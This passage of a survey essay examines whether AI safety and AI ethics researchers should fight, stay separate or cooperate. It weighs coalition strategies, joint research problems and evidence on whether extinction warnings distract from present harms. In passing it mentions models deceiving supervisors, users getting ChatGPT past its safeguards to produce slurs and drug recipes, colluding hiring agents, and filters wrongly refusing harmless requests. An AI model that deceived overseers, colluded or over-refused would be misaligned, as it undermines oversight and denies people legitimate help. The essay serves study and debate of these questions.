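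Putting extinction first doesn't require hostility to AI ethics. Hinton called the replacement of humans by machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added in the same sentence that people needed to confront those problems urgently. Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of omitting that qualification when they quoted him. Häggström had expected to find each community telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He is hardly a neutral observer and relies on a selection of articles and conversations, although the counts of confrontational papers tend to support his finding.

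Some of the reluctance on the safety side is about method. Roytburg and Miller describe a "scoping argument" that AI ethics researchers call for justice or inclusivity without specifying what an engineer should change in a model's design or training. A safety researcher who accepts this argument has little reason to write papers with ethics researchers, but could still support the same law.

But much of AI ethics is already technical. *Gender Shades* gave companies error rates that they could try to reduce. Other recommendations are meant for legislators or employers and don't need to be translated into code, such as a recommendation that a city not buy face recognition software. AI safety researchers have a similar problem, since "human values" are no easier to specify than "justice". The scoping argument therefore depends on the historical claim that findings from AI ethics have rarely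 changed how developers build their systems.

Campaigners worry instead that allies would dilute their message. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes the work of ControlAI, which warns politicians about extinction. Some people advised the group to concentrate on "current issues" rather than extinction, but Alfour says they were wrong. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 lawmakers in the UK, and 112 have supported its campaign about superintelligence and binding regulation.

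A campaign that forms an alliance might also lose its supporters on one side of politics. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, Sun argues that Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and others on the American tech right have tied AI safety to "woke" identity politics in Washington. Tegmark jokes about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition" against superintelligence, stretching from Sanders to the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. A joint platform with researchers who study racial bias might please Sanders's supporters but drive away Bannon's.

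Alfour's figures show that a narrow message can win endorsements, but ControlAI had no broader campaign to compare it with, and an endorsement is not yet a law. The pause letter warned of propaganda and unemployment as well as loss of control, and still gathered more than 33,000 signatures. The fear of dilution makes sense only if hearing about both kinds of danger makes legislators less likely to act on extinction than hearing about extinction alone. Even then, it would be a reason to avoid a shared public message, but would not prevent joint research.

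### Separate work without hostility

Other researchers see no need for the two communities to fight or ally. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give a good argument for this view, even though they want more cooperation on shared research problems. They doubt that merging the communities, or their worldviews, would be desirable, because separate communities can pursue "parallel, independent lines of inquiry" that a forced synthesis would dilute.

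Independence might be valuable because it makes two teams less likely to miss the same fault. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault in an AI model. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4%. If they share the same assumptions and methods, they will tend to overlook the same things, and the chance may be close to 20%. AI safety and AI ethics researchers start with different suspicions. A safety researcher might look for signs that a model is deceiving its supervisors, while an ethics researcher might check whether the model works worse for people who speak a certain dialect.

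A merger could also hide disagreement. Many safety researchers want to make AGI safe, whereas Gebru thinks nobody should try to build it. If they wrote a paper together on safe and fair AGI, they would have to leave out the question of whether to build it, or the more powerful partner would decide it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see some value even in open confrontation, because it shows what evidence each side trusts and whom it treats as an authority.

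Separation can also happen inside a single organisation. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, suggest giving different concerns to separate teams or departments, so that neither side has to win an argument about priorities before work starts. They also favour broad collaborations and think the usual picture of two opposed camps is largely false. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find a similar advantage in compartmentalized coexistence, which lets groups present a united front to regulators without resolving their differences. Researchers who stay out of the dispute may also protect their funding from political polarisation.

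But independence helps only if somebody compares the results. In the example, the second team's discovery is useful only if it reaches the people who can repair the model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers in isolated fields rediscover each other's concepts without knowing it and neglect problems that lie between the fields. Researchers on each side also keep their caricatures of the other, such as the belief that all safety researchers are committed longtermists or that AI ethics researchers deny what AI can do. Researchers in both fields already ignore the other field in most of their papers, so neither community seems in much danger from too much contact.

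That reply doesn't address the worry about hidden disagreement. But the worry applies mainly to joint research, so someone who wants the research kept separate could still support a coalition.

The argument from diversity assumes that closer contact would make the two communities think alike. This is most likely if one has much more money or prestige than the other, because the weaker community would probably adopt the stronger one's questions. If they had similar standing, contact might just as easily help each notice what it had missed.

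## The case for working together

Most people who want AI safety and AI ethics researchers to cooperate do not expect them to settle their differences first. Some propose a coalition to press for laws that both communities support. Others propose joint research, because they think the communities already study parts of the same problems. Writers often use phrases such as "bridging the gap" for both proposals, but the two proposals face different objections.

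### Acting together without agreeing

The main idea behind the coalition proposals comes from law. Judges on the same court often disagree about morality and the purpose of law, yet they have to decide many cases together, and quickly. According to *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994), they manage this through incompletely theorized agreements, in which they agree on a result and a modest reason for it but leave their deeper principles out of the decision. Voters and legislators do the same. Some people support laws protecting endangered species because they feel an obligation to nature, some because they want stable ecosystems, and some because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

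One of Sunstein's examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had the data to do so. The commission gave up on both theories and started from the average sentences that judges had imposed in the past.

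Sunstein thinks such agreements make losing easier to bear, because the court has ruled against the losers in one case without rejecting their whole outlook, and they may win the next one. The agreements also let people show respect by not attacking each other's deepest commitments unnecessarily. But people can agree on a bad rule, and Sunstein grants that the commission may have copied the ignorance or prejudice of earlier judges.

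*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies the idea to AI policy. It proposes that researchers with near-term and long-term concerns work together on selected policies while still disagreeing about why those policies matter. For example, both groups might work against disinformation, the first to protect public debate now and the second because they think a society unable to agree on facts would handle a later crisis badly. Stix and Maas accept that such agreements are brittle and may be only a stopgap.

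They also recognise the danger of agreeing on principles too vague to guide anyone. In Sunstein's account, legislators often agree that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leave an agency to work out what that means, so people who never joined the agreement make the important decisions. AI safety and AI ethics groups could easily both endorse "responsible AI" and likewise leave others to decide what it means. Agreeing on a specific rule is harder but commits them to more.

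The comparison with judges is imperfect, because judges must decide the case in front of them, whereas campaigners can walk away. Sunstein also notes that democratic politics, unlike a court, has no taboo against arguing from grand theories, and that the women's movement and the environmental movement both did so. Campaigners might therefore object to keeping quiet about extinction or injustice for the sake of an ally. The best reply is that the agreement covers only the shared campaign, and each group can still give its own reasons everywhere else. The history of other movements may show whether coalitions last on these terms.

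### How an agreement on audits could break

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would require AI companies to let independent auditors test their systems. AI ethics groups support it because companies have little reason to look for discrimination in their own products, and because an outside report would help someone unfairly refused a job challenge the decision. AI safety groups support it because a company in a hurry might release a model without checking whether it deceives its supervisors or could help someone build a weapon. Both want auditors who are not chosen by the company and who have a legal right to inspect the system. They can agree on this without discussing whether AI might cause human extinction.

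They would start to disagree when somebody had to write the details:

| Question | What an AI ethics group might want | What an AI safety group might want |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | Any that affect people's lives, including simple hiring software | The most capable models, even if only the company itself uses them |
| When? | Repeatedly after release, wherever people use the system | Before release, and perhaps during training |
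| Who sees the results? | The public, and especially the people affected | Regulators first, because some details could help criminals |
| What follows a failure? | Compensation, and an end to that use of the system | A delay to the model's release or further training |

These differences can all be reconciled. The bill could cover both kinds of system and require auditors to publish everything except dangerous technical details. Such a bill would cost more, but both groups could support it.

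A partial offer is a greater threat. If the companies offered to stop fighting the bill on the condition that it cover only the few largest models, the safety groups would get most of what they wanted and the ethics groups almost nothing. An offer to audit only hiring and lending software would tempt the ethics groups in the same way. Each side supported the bill for its own reasons, so a side that got most of what it wanted would have no reason of its own to refuse.

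The partners could promise in advance to oppose any bill that contained only one partner's demands. But to keep that promise, one of them would have to give up a law it badly wanted. The partners would therefore have to trust each other to some extent, or at least expect to need each other again, even though they had agreed on the bill without doing either.

### Finding a common opponent

Other writers have tried to unite the two communities by proposing a different division between allies and opponents. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists start with existing AI and ask how it affects society, while many futurists start with a concern for humanity's long-term prospects and become interested in AI because it might affect those prospects. Baum suggests that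 both should care more about the division between "societalists", who want AI developed for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who want it developed for its own sake.

According to Baum, societalists of both kinds could work together to encourage other AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, look for technical methods that would make any AI system more beneficial, and promote policies that improve the effects of AI in general. Baum adds that emphasising near-term AI will often be best, because policymakers and most AI researchers are more interested in it.

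That advice would worry anyone whose priority is preventing extinction, since a campaign that always leads with near-term problems might never get to the others. Baum's categories are also too broad. Someone who wants to build AI as fast as possible because it will cure diseases is a societalist by this definition, but would be an unlikely ally for people who want companies to slow down.

Häggström deals with this problem by treating such people as a third camp. AI accelerationists, among whom he counts LeCun and Andreessen, think the greatest danger is that caution and regulation will delay AI's benefits. With three camps, any two can combine against the third. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström places in AI ethics, argued against Bengio and Tegmark about whether AI poses an existential risk. Torres, by contrast, groups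 AI safety with accelerationism. Häggström wants AI ethics and AI safety to combine against the accelerationists, because both want companies to take risks seriously. In the 2026 book-chapter version of his essay, he argues that the conflict between the two fields rests mostly on misunderstandings.

Häggström also borrows an argument from the blogger Scott Alexander. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users soon found ways to make it produce racist slurs and instructions for cooking methamphetamine, although the company had tried to prevent both. Alexander concluded that people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared that AI would kill them had the same problem, in that the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs".

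This argument covers only part of AI ethics. A face recognition system that works exactly as the police intend is under control, but many AI ethics researchers would still object to it. The companies that build systems they cannot control often also sell systems people object to, so a common opponent is a better basis for the alliance than a common technical failure.

The most serious objection is Torres's prediction that safety researchers will eventually rejoin the race. Häggström admits that some facts support this view. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI while racing to build more powerful models. Until about 2022, many safety researchers also avoided talking about slowing AI down because they feared seeming hostile to technology. An AI ethics group might reasonably fear that such allies would use its reputation to make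 the companies look responsible.

However, the heads of three companies cannot speak for everyone who works on AI safety, and many safety researchers now ask for the slowdown they once avoided mentioning. A coalition could also choose its members by what they publicly support, such as legal limits on the companies, instead of by their community. This would exclude anyone who only talks about danger, though it could not guarantee that members would keep their positions.

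### Whether the two fields study different things

The case for joint research begins with the claim that the fields are less separate than they look. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argues that people who worry about the distant future should care about present issues, because the policies, research directions and working relationships that form now could affect what happens later. It also argues that people who work on present issues could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

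An AI ethics researcher could object that this treats present harms as practice for future ones. If a safety researcher studies biased lending software only to learn how to regulate superintelligence, the people refused loans are incidental. But researchers with different motives often work together, and a method that reduces bias helps borrowers whatever its inventor hoped to learn. The objection becomes serious when motives determine which problems researchers study, because the safety researcher would drop any present harm that taught them nothing about future ones.

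The words "near-term" and "long-term" are part of the difficulty. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that researchers use them inconsistently and that they combine several separate questions: how advanced the AI system is, how soon its effects will occur, how certain they are and how extreme they might be. A researcher from either field could study how a government could use today's face recognition to suppress dissent for generations, a topic that involves existing technology but lasting and extreme effects. Häggström wants to abandon "long-term" because many experts now expect the decisive advances within years. Bristow and colleagues add that calling discrimination a "near-term" problem wrongly implies that it will soon go away.

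Better labels may not change what people disagree about. If most researchers who study advanced AI also study effects that are uncertain and extreme, classifying researchers by the four questions will produce roughly the same two groups. Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme is still useful for finding the exceptions and identifying subjects that neither group has studied.

Bristow and colleagues go further and reject the picture of two camps. People disagree about whether current models are a real advance, whether companies should publish their models for anyone to use, and whether talk of extinction benefits the industry, among other things. A person's answer to one of these questions doesn't always predict their answer to another. On both the political left and right, some people take uncontrollable AI seriously and others do not. Bristow and colleagues worry that if everyone keeps describing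 two hostile camps, people will start behaving as though they belonged to one.

Bristow and colleagues' remedies include "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side or criticise their own. An AI ethics researcher might say that some recent advances in AI are real, or a safety researcher might rebuke colleagues who dismiss discrimination. Such statements matter because people with mixed views may keep quiet if they believe everyone around them disagrees. Bristow and colleagues also suggest testing disputed claims by experiment and letting citizens' assemblies help decide how AI should behave.

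The best argument against them is in their own account. They identify a root disagreement about how likely AI systems are to escape human control, which they say drives many of the other disputes, including those about urgency, funding and good faith. If so, the two-camp picture is crude but captures something important. They would reply that a difference of opinion, even a deep one, doesn't have to become a difference of identity. They don't pretend that crossing sides is easy, and they left out the names of everyone who commented on their draft, along with some of their references, because the subject was too sensitive.

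### Widening the idea of safety

Some writers would unite research on AI safety and AI ethics by broadening the definition of safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that many definitions of the field cover only, or mainly, catastrophes caused by future systems. It argues for a broader definition with no sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and other ones, so that a researcher working on faulty medical software would be doing AI safety too. Some safety researchers would fear that the most extreme risks could get lost if the field included every harm that AI can do. But a field can set priorities without excluding less urgent problems, just as medicine covers both colds and cancer without confusing the two.

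The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson also wanted to change who does the work. In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, they called for a sociotechnical approach, which means studying an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. A medical chatbot might pass every laboratory test and still be dangerous in a hospital where tired staff have no time to check its answers. Lazar and Nelson argued that technologists alone should not decide which risks count or whose values an AI system should follow.

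Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see sociotechnical safety as a natural meeting place, but find it unclear what the term means in practice and how the work differs from other AI safety research. They suggest that calls for such work may help explain why many safety papers mention ethical concerns without engaging deeply with them. This is a form of co-optation, in which one community adopts another's language to hide that it has changed nothing else. A funder could check for co-optation by asking whether the social scientists on a project had changed its questions or methods.

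Kasirzadeh offers a different connection in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). Most discussion of existential risk concerns what she calls the decisive kind, a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. She contrasts this with accumulative existential risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it collapses permanently after a shock it could once have survived.

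For example, AI-generated disinformation might destroy trust in elections, while automated surveillance silences critics and rapid job losses reduce tax revenue. The government, now poor and distrusted, puts off repairs to its electricity grid. When criminals use AI to attack the grid, nobody can organise a recovery, and the failure spreads to similarly weakened countries. A healthy society could have coped with any one of these problems. On this view, some of the harms AI ethics researchers study are also early stages of the catastrophe AI safety researchers want to prevent. Müller and Spielkamp describe a similar slow route to disaster.

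Showing that such harms would end in extinction or permanent collapse is much harder than showing that they would do great damage. Societies have survived propaganda, mass unemployment and war, often all at once, and most later recovered. If every serious harm counted as a step towards existential catastrophe, the idea also wouldn't help anyone choose between them. But Kasirzadeh's hypothesis needs only some harms to reinforce each other, and researchers could investigate which ones do. An economist and a security specialist might find, for instance, that disinformation makes cyberattacks much more damaging but that biased advertising does not.

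The hypothesis also does not change the case for decisive risk. A safety researcher who expects a sudden takeover in five years will not be reassured by stronger institutions, and an AI ethics researcher may insist that a wrongful arrest matters even if it leads to nothing worse. Both can study how harms accumulate without giving up these beliefs.

### Five problems for joint research

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for specific problems that both communities could work on, rather than trying to merge them. They had a language model sort the contents of the 163 papers that confront the other field, coexist with it or try to bridge the two, which produced 15 themes. Papers from the two fields took up each theme at similar rates, and in only about 1% of cases did a paper flatly reject a risk or a remedy. From these themes they drew five problems, which are broad enough for many different studies.

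The largest opportunity for collaboration is in working out what tests of AI systems can prove, which about three quarters of the papers from each field discuss. AI ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. AI safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true might only be detecting the word "not". A joint team could use a popular honesty test to predict how several models will behave with real patients and with users who try to manipulate them, then check whether the predictions hold.

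Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Methods for removing toxic language have made models less accurate on text about marginalised groups, and making a system both private and robust is mathematically harder than making it either one. Researchers could study this by building four versions of a model: one with no safeguards, one with a filter against dangerous requests, one with an adjustment for fairness, and one with both. They would measure how often each version refuses harmless questions in different dialects and how often it gives dangerous help. Suppose the filter raised wrongful refusals from 2% to 3% in standard English but from 2% to 10% in a minority dialect. The team would know that the filter mainly disadvantaged speakers of the minority dialect, and whether the fairness adjustment reduced that disadvantage or weakened the filter.

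The third problem is whether companies should release open models, which anyone can download and alter. Safety researchers worry about misuse, while ethics researchers worry that a few companies will control the technology and price others out. These concerns usually appear in separate papers. A joint study could measure how cheaply an attacker can strip the safeguards from an open model, and what a hospital in a poor country would lose if it could use the model only through the company's paid service. Regulators could then compare the two results for the same model.

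Only six of the papers discuss whether many AI systems can be unsafe together when each is safe alone. Suppose three employers use hiring software that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the programs make independent errors, all three employers will reject 0.8% of qualified applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the programs are built on the same model and make the same errors, all three will reject 20%. Researchers could simulate such a job market with AI agents, and use the same simulation to count the applicants rejected by every employer and to check whether the agents collude.

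The last problem is how public oversight can work when companies are racing each other. Papers from both fields largely agree that competition weakens safety precautions. But 13 of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety discuss public oversight, compared with one of the 21 from AI ethics. AI ethics researchers know a good deal about auditing, so this looks like a missed opportunity. A joint study could test whether companies spend less time testing their models when a rival has just released one, and whether this effect is smaller where outside auditors have legal powers.

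The list has two weaknesses as evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check the model's sorting against independent human judgement. They also drew the themes from papers whose authors had already shown an interest in the other field, so the list covers what willing researchers discuss and is not evidence that unwilling ones would join them. Judging whether such projects succeed requires looking at the record of actual joint work.

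The worry about hidden disagreement applies here too, since even many joint papers on benchmarks would not settle whether anyone should build AGI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that they set aside cases where the two fields have incompatible goals, and that bridging the fields might weaken AI governance in some of those cases.

They answer that researchers should distinguish disputes about facts from conflicts of values. The team testing four versions of a model could agree on every measurement and still disagree about how many wrongful refusals are acceptable for each dangerous answer blocked. It could publish the measurements jointly and the two judgements separately, so that readers would not mistake agreement about the measurements for agreement about values.

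## Do warnings of catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

The distraction argument is a causal claim, and its predictions differ by audience. If warnings of extinction distract the public, people who have just read one should worry less about discrimination or lost jobs. If they distract editors, articles about present harms should become scarcer or less prominent as articles about extinction multiply. If they distract lawmakers, present harms should get fewer hearings and weaker laws than they otherwise would. The claim could be true of only some audiences, because a reader can worry about two dangers at once, but newspapers have limited space on the front page and Senate committees have limited time for hearings.

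Limited attention alone doesn't show that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms because, as Häggström argued, the total attention to AI's dangers may not be fixed. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, points out that the warnings might instead take attention from subjects unrelated to AI. Simple before-and-after comparisons are also unreliable, because the warnings multiplied in spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many kinds of interest in AI were growing at once. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT set off the rush of investment in AI, which then led to more fear of catastrophe.

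### What the public worries about

The best evidence concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with the articles' opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

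Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed these ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

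| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
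| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential risks seem more plausible, but they did not reliably reduce concern about immediate ones. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are positive, although only one of those is clearly different from zero. Participants considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

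The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Study 3 did not replicate it. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so any real drop among its participants was probably smaller than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. But the two results are not strictly comparable, because Study 3 had no British participants and its participants rated every statement, whereas those in Study 2 rated one of each kind.

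Warnings of extinction may also attract less public attention than warnings of more immediate dangers. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that people are more concerned about immediate dangers, such as job losses and damage to mental health. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, and the test was partly meant to find effective slogans, but the result agrees with the ratings Hoes and Gilardi collected.

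Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The experiments cannot support much more than that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they leave open what happens to institutional agendas and regulators' attention. They also did not make the two kinds of warning compete for space. The existential group read five headlines that the control group did not, whereas an editor who prints a story about extinction may drop one about a wrongful arrest, and readers cannot become worried about a story they never see. And participants answered after a single set of headlines, so the experiments could not detect an effect that builds up over months of coverage.

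### What editors print

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 news articles from 27 countries that reported dangers or harms of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and a third (32.9%) covered legal and rights-related risks, including privacy and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% and environmental damage in 1.9%.

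These shares put a rough limit on how much coverage warnings of extinction could have displaced. Discrimination and bias appeared in 13.0% of the articles. If editors had replaced every article on existential risk with one on discrimination, that share would have risen to about 20%. This would have been a large increase in coverage of discrimination, but most news about AI's dangers would have been unaffected. Environmental damage got even less coverage than extinction, as critics like Bender might expect. But jobs and deception got far more coverage than extinction, so they are at least as likely to have displaced coverage of environmental damage.

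The figures are approximate. The study counts a front-page investigation and a short item equally, and it leaves out most articles behind paywalls. The language model also sorted imperfectly, although for the categories above it found at least 70% of the examples that human readers had identified.

If extinction and discrimination compete for space in the news, outlets that print more about one should print less about the other. In the same study, right-wing outlets covered existential risk more often than left-wing ones (9.1% of articles against 6.8%). Yet Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, found that right-wing American outlets also had the highest share of articles on discrimination and toxic content (36.1%, against 24.9% for left-wing ones). This counts only slightly against the distraction argument, because the outlets meant different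 things by discrimination. Right-wing outlets complained of chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-wing ones reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour.

Neither study tests whether coverage of one danger fell as coverage of the other rose, which would require following the same outlets over time. Large-scale research on how people discuss AI is still fairly scarce, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026).

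Grunewald did look at change over time, using Google searches. After the warnings of spring 2023, searches for "AI ethics", algorithmic bias and copyright all increased, as did searches for most of the AI ethics researchers and organisations on Grunewald's list. Grunewald also tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from the effect of general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they normally vary), searches for Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group Buolamwini founded, rose by 0.3, and searches about copyright fell by 0.3.

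Grunewald treats copyright as the only topic that may have lost attention, but the estimate for "AI ethics" was also slightly negative (−0.1), with a margin of error that excludes zero. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side, admits that the model probably omits other influences. The estimates are weak evidence, and they describe what the public looked for, which may differ from what editors printed.

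### What lawmakers do

The strongest evidence for distraction comes from the international AI safety summit that the British government hosted in November 2023. Of its four roundtables on risks, Grunewald counts three on subjects related to existential risk and one on democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments could handle bias and misinformation better. But the distraction argument is most plausible at an event like a summit, because the organisers fix the number of sessions in advance, so time spent on one subject is unavailable for another.

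Legislation is less constrained. A few days before the summit, the Biden administration issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive".

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that present harms were pushed aside, but mostly by optimism. Industry witnesses and senators repeatedly agreed that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it and that America had to stay ahead of China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that future tools might help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. Senators tended to repeat such promises without the qualification.

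The same beliefs worked against people who feared extinction. At the second hearing, where Bengio and Russell testified after signing the pause letter, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach looked for beliefs that witnesses and senators shared, and did not measure how long they spent on each danger. But two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so senators spent some time on present harms alone.

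Lawmakers in US states have passed many more laws on present harms than on catastrophe. According to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, they enacted 99 laws on AI in 2024 and 144 in 2025. Of the 2025 laws, 67 dealt with deepfakes and only two, in California and New York, were safety laws for the most advanced models. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports a similar pattern. States had enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots and at least six on health insurers' use of AI, while only Illinois was about to add a safety law for advanced models.

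AI ethics researchers nevertheless suffered an important loss, which Brennen describes as a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado, for example, greatly narrowed the law it had passed in 2024. Laws about catastrophe probably didn't cause this, since so few states passed any. Brennen thinks pressure from the Trump administration helped steer states towards certain subjects. In December 2025 the president ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws but indicated that rules on child safety would be left alone. If another issue crowded out discrimination in 2026, it was more likely child safety, also a present harm, than extinction.

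The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* uses a language model to rate how well more than 1,000 laws, proposals and standards, most of them American, cover different risks. Environmental harm and the concentration of power are among the least covered, and Gebru and her co-authors complained in 2023 that the second was neglected. But the most covered risks include security flaws, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency, which are not mainly concerns about catastrophe. The Initiative warns that the ratings show only broad patterns. They also measure what the documents contain, not how much time legislators spent on them. One safety bill that companies fight for a year could take more of a legislature's time than ten uncontroversial laws on deepfakes.

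### When climate campaigners feared a distraction

Climate campaigners had a similar dispute, which began earlier. It concerned two responses to global warming. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, while adaptation means preparing for the effects of warming, for example by building sea walls or planting hardier crops. Policymakers considered both in the 1980s, but by the early 1990s many advocates of mitigation saw adaptation as an excuse for inaction. In 1992, the year before he became US vice-president, Al Gore wrote that adaptation showed "an arrogant faith in our ability to react in time".

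In *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, a 2007 commentary in *Nature*, Pielke, Prins and colleagues made the opposite accusation, that the focus on emissions was distracting governments from the main causes of climate disasters. Officials in the Philippines had begun to worry about the sea rising by 1 to 3 millimetres a year but overlooked groundwater pumping, which was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more. Similarly, one study projected that the number of people at risk of malaria would double by 2080 even without climate change, which would add at most 7%.

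The rules of the UN negotiations reinforced the neglect of adaptation. In *Misdefining "climate change"*, Pielke (2005) argued that the UN climate convention biased policy against adaptation by defining climate change too narrowly, as only the changes caused by human activity. Adaptation therefore meant coping with the extra damage from those changes, and a country that flooded every year could claim help only with the additional flooding. Pielke and colleagues added that rich countries' contributions under the Kyoto Protocol were voluntary, and that these countries could in principle avoid the costs by cutting emissions instead.

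Pielke and his co-authors were campaigning for adaptation, so they had a reason to make the taboo sound strong. But other people remembered it too. Pacific Standard's *Pushing Past the Taboo of Climate Adaptation* quotes Richard Klein, a climate specialist at the Stockholm Environment Institute, as saying that "people thought that adaptation meant giving up on mitigation efforts". Some critics still assumed this after the taboo had begun to lift. Prins and Rayner wrote in 2007 that adaptation and mitigation "must go hand in hand", yet Inkstain's *Adaptation and Mitigation* (2007) complained that critics accused them of choosing adaptation over mitigation.

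### How adaptation became respectable

The UN negotiations changed gradually. At Marrakech in 2001, governments agreed to create three funds that could pay for adaptation. One of them, the Adaptation Fund, would receive a 2% levy on carbon credits from emission-cutting projects in developing countries, so more mitigation would mean more money for adaptation. In 2002, developing countries used the Delhi Declaration to demand greater attention to adaptation. But in 2007 the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate science, reported in *TS.5 Current knowledge about responding to climate change* that adaptation was happening only "on a very limited basis".

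That year's conference in Bali made adaptation a main subject of talks on a new agreement. At Cancún in 2010, governments declared that adaptation must have the same priority as mitigation. The Paris Agreement of 2015 set a global goal for adaptation alongside its limits on warming, and under it finance for developing countries should aim for a balance between adaptation and mitigation.

Climate finance has never been balanced between mitigation and adaptation, but it has moved in that direction. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adaptation's share of the climate finance that developed countries provide or raise for developing ones grew from about 17% in 2016 to 28% in 2022. Both kinds of finance increased in dollars, adaptation from roughly $10 billion to $32 billion and mitigation from about $42 billion to $70 billion. Mitigation finance was therefore not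 cut as adaptation finance grew, although it might have increased more otherwise.

By then, damage had become visible, and Klein credited two decades of hurricanes, droughts and floods with making people adapt "whether we like it or not". Emissions had also kept rising, so some warming was now unavoidable. Poorer countries, which expected to suffer most, pressed their case, and they were hard to ignore because UN climate talks work by consensus. Gore said their vulnerability was one reason he changed his mind. Pielke's *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* quotes him admitting he once thought adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention". Adaptation then got separate funds, so its supporters did not have to win every argument against mitigation. Pressure from poorer countries probably did most to change the negotiations, while the visible damage better explains why campaigners elsewhere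 accepted adaptation.

### How far the climate comparison holds

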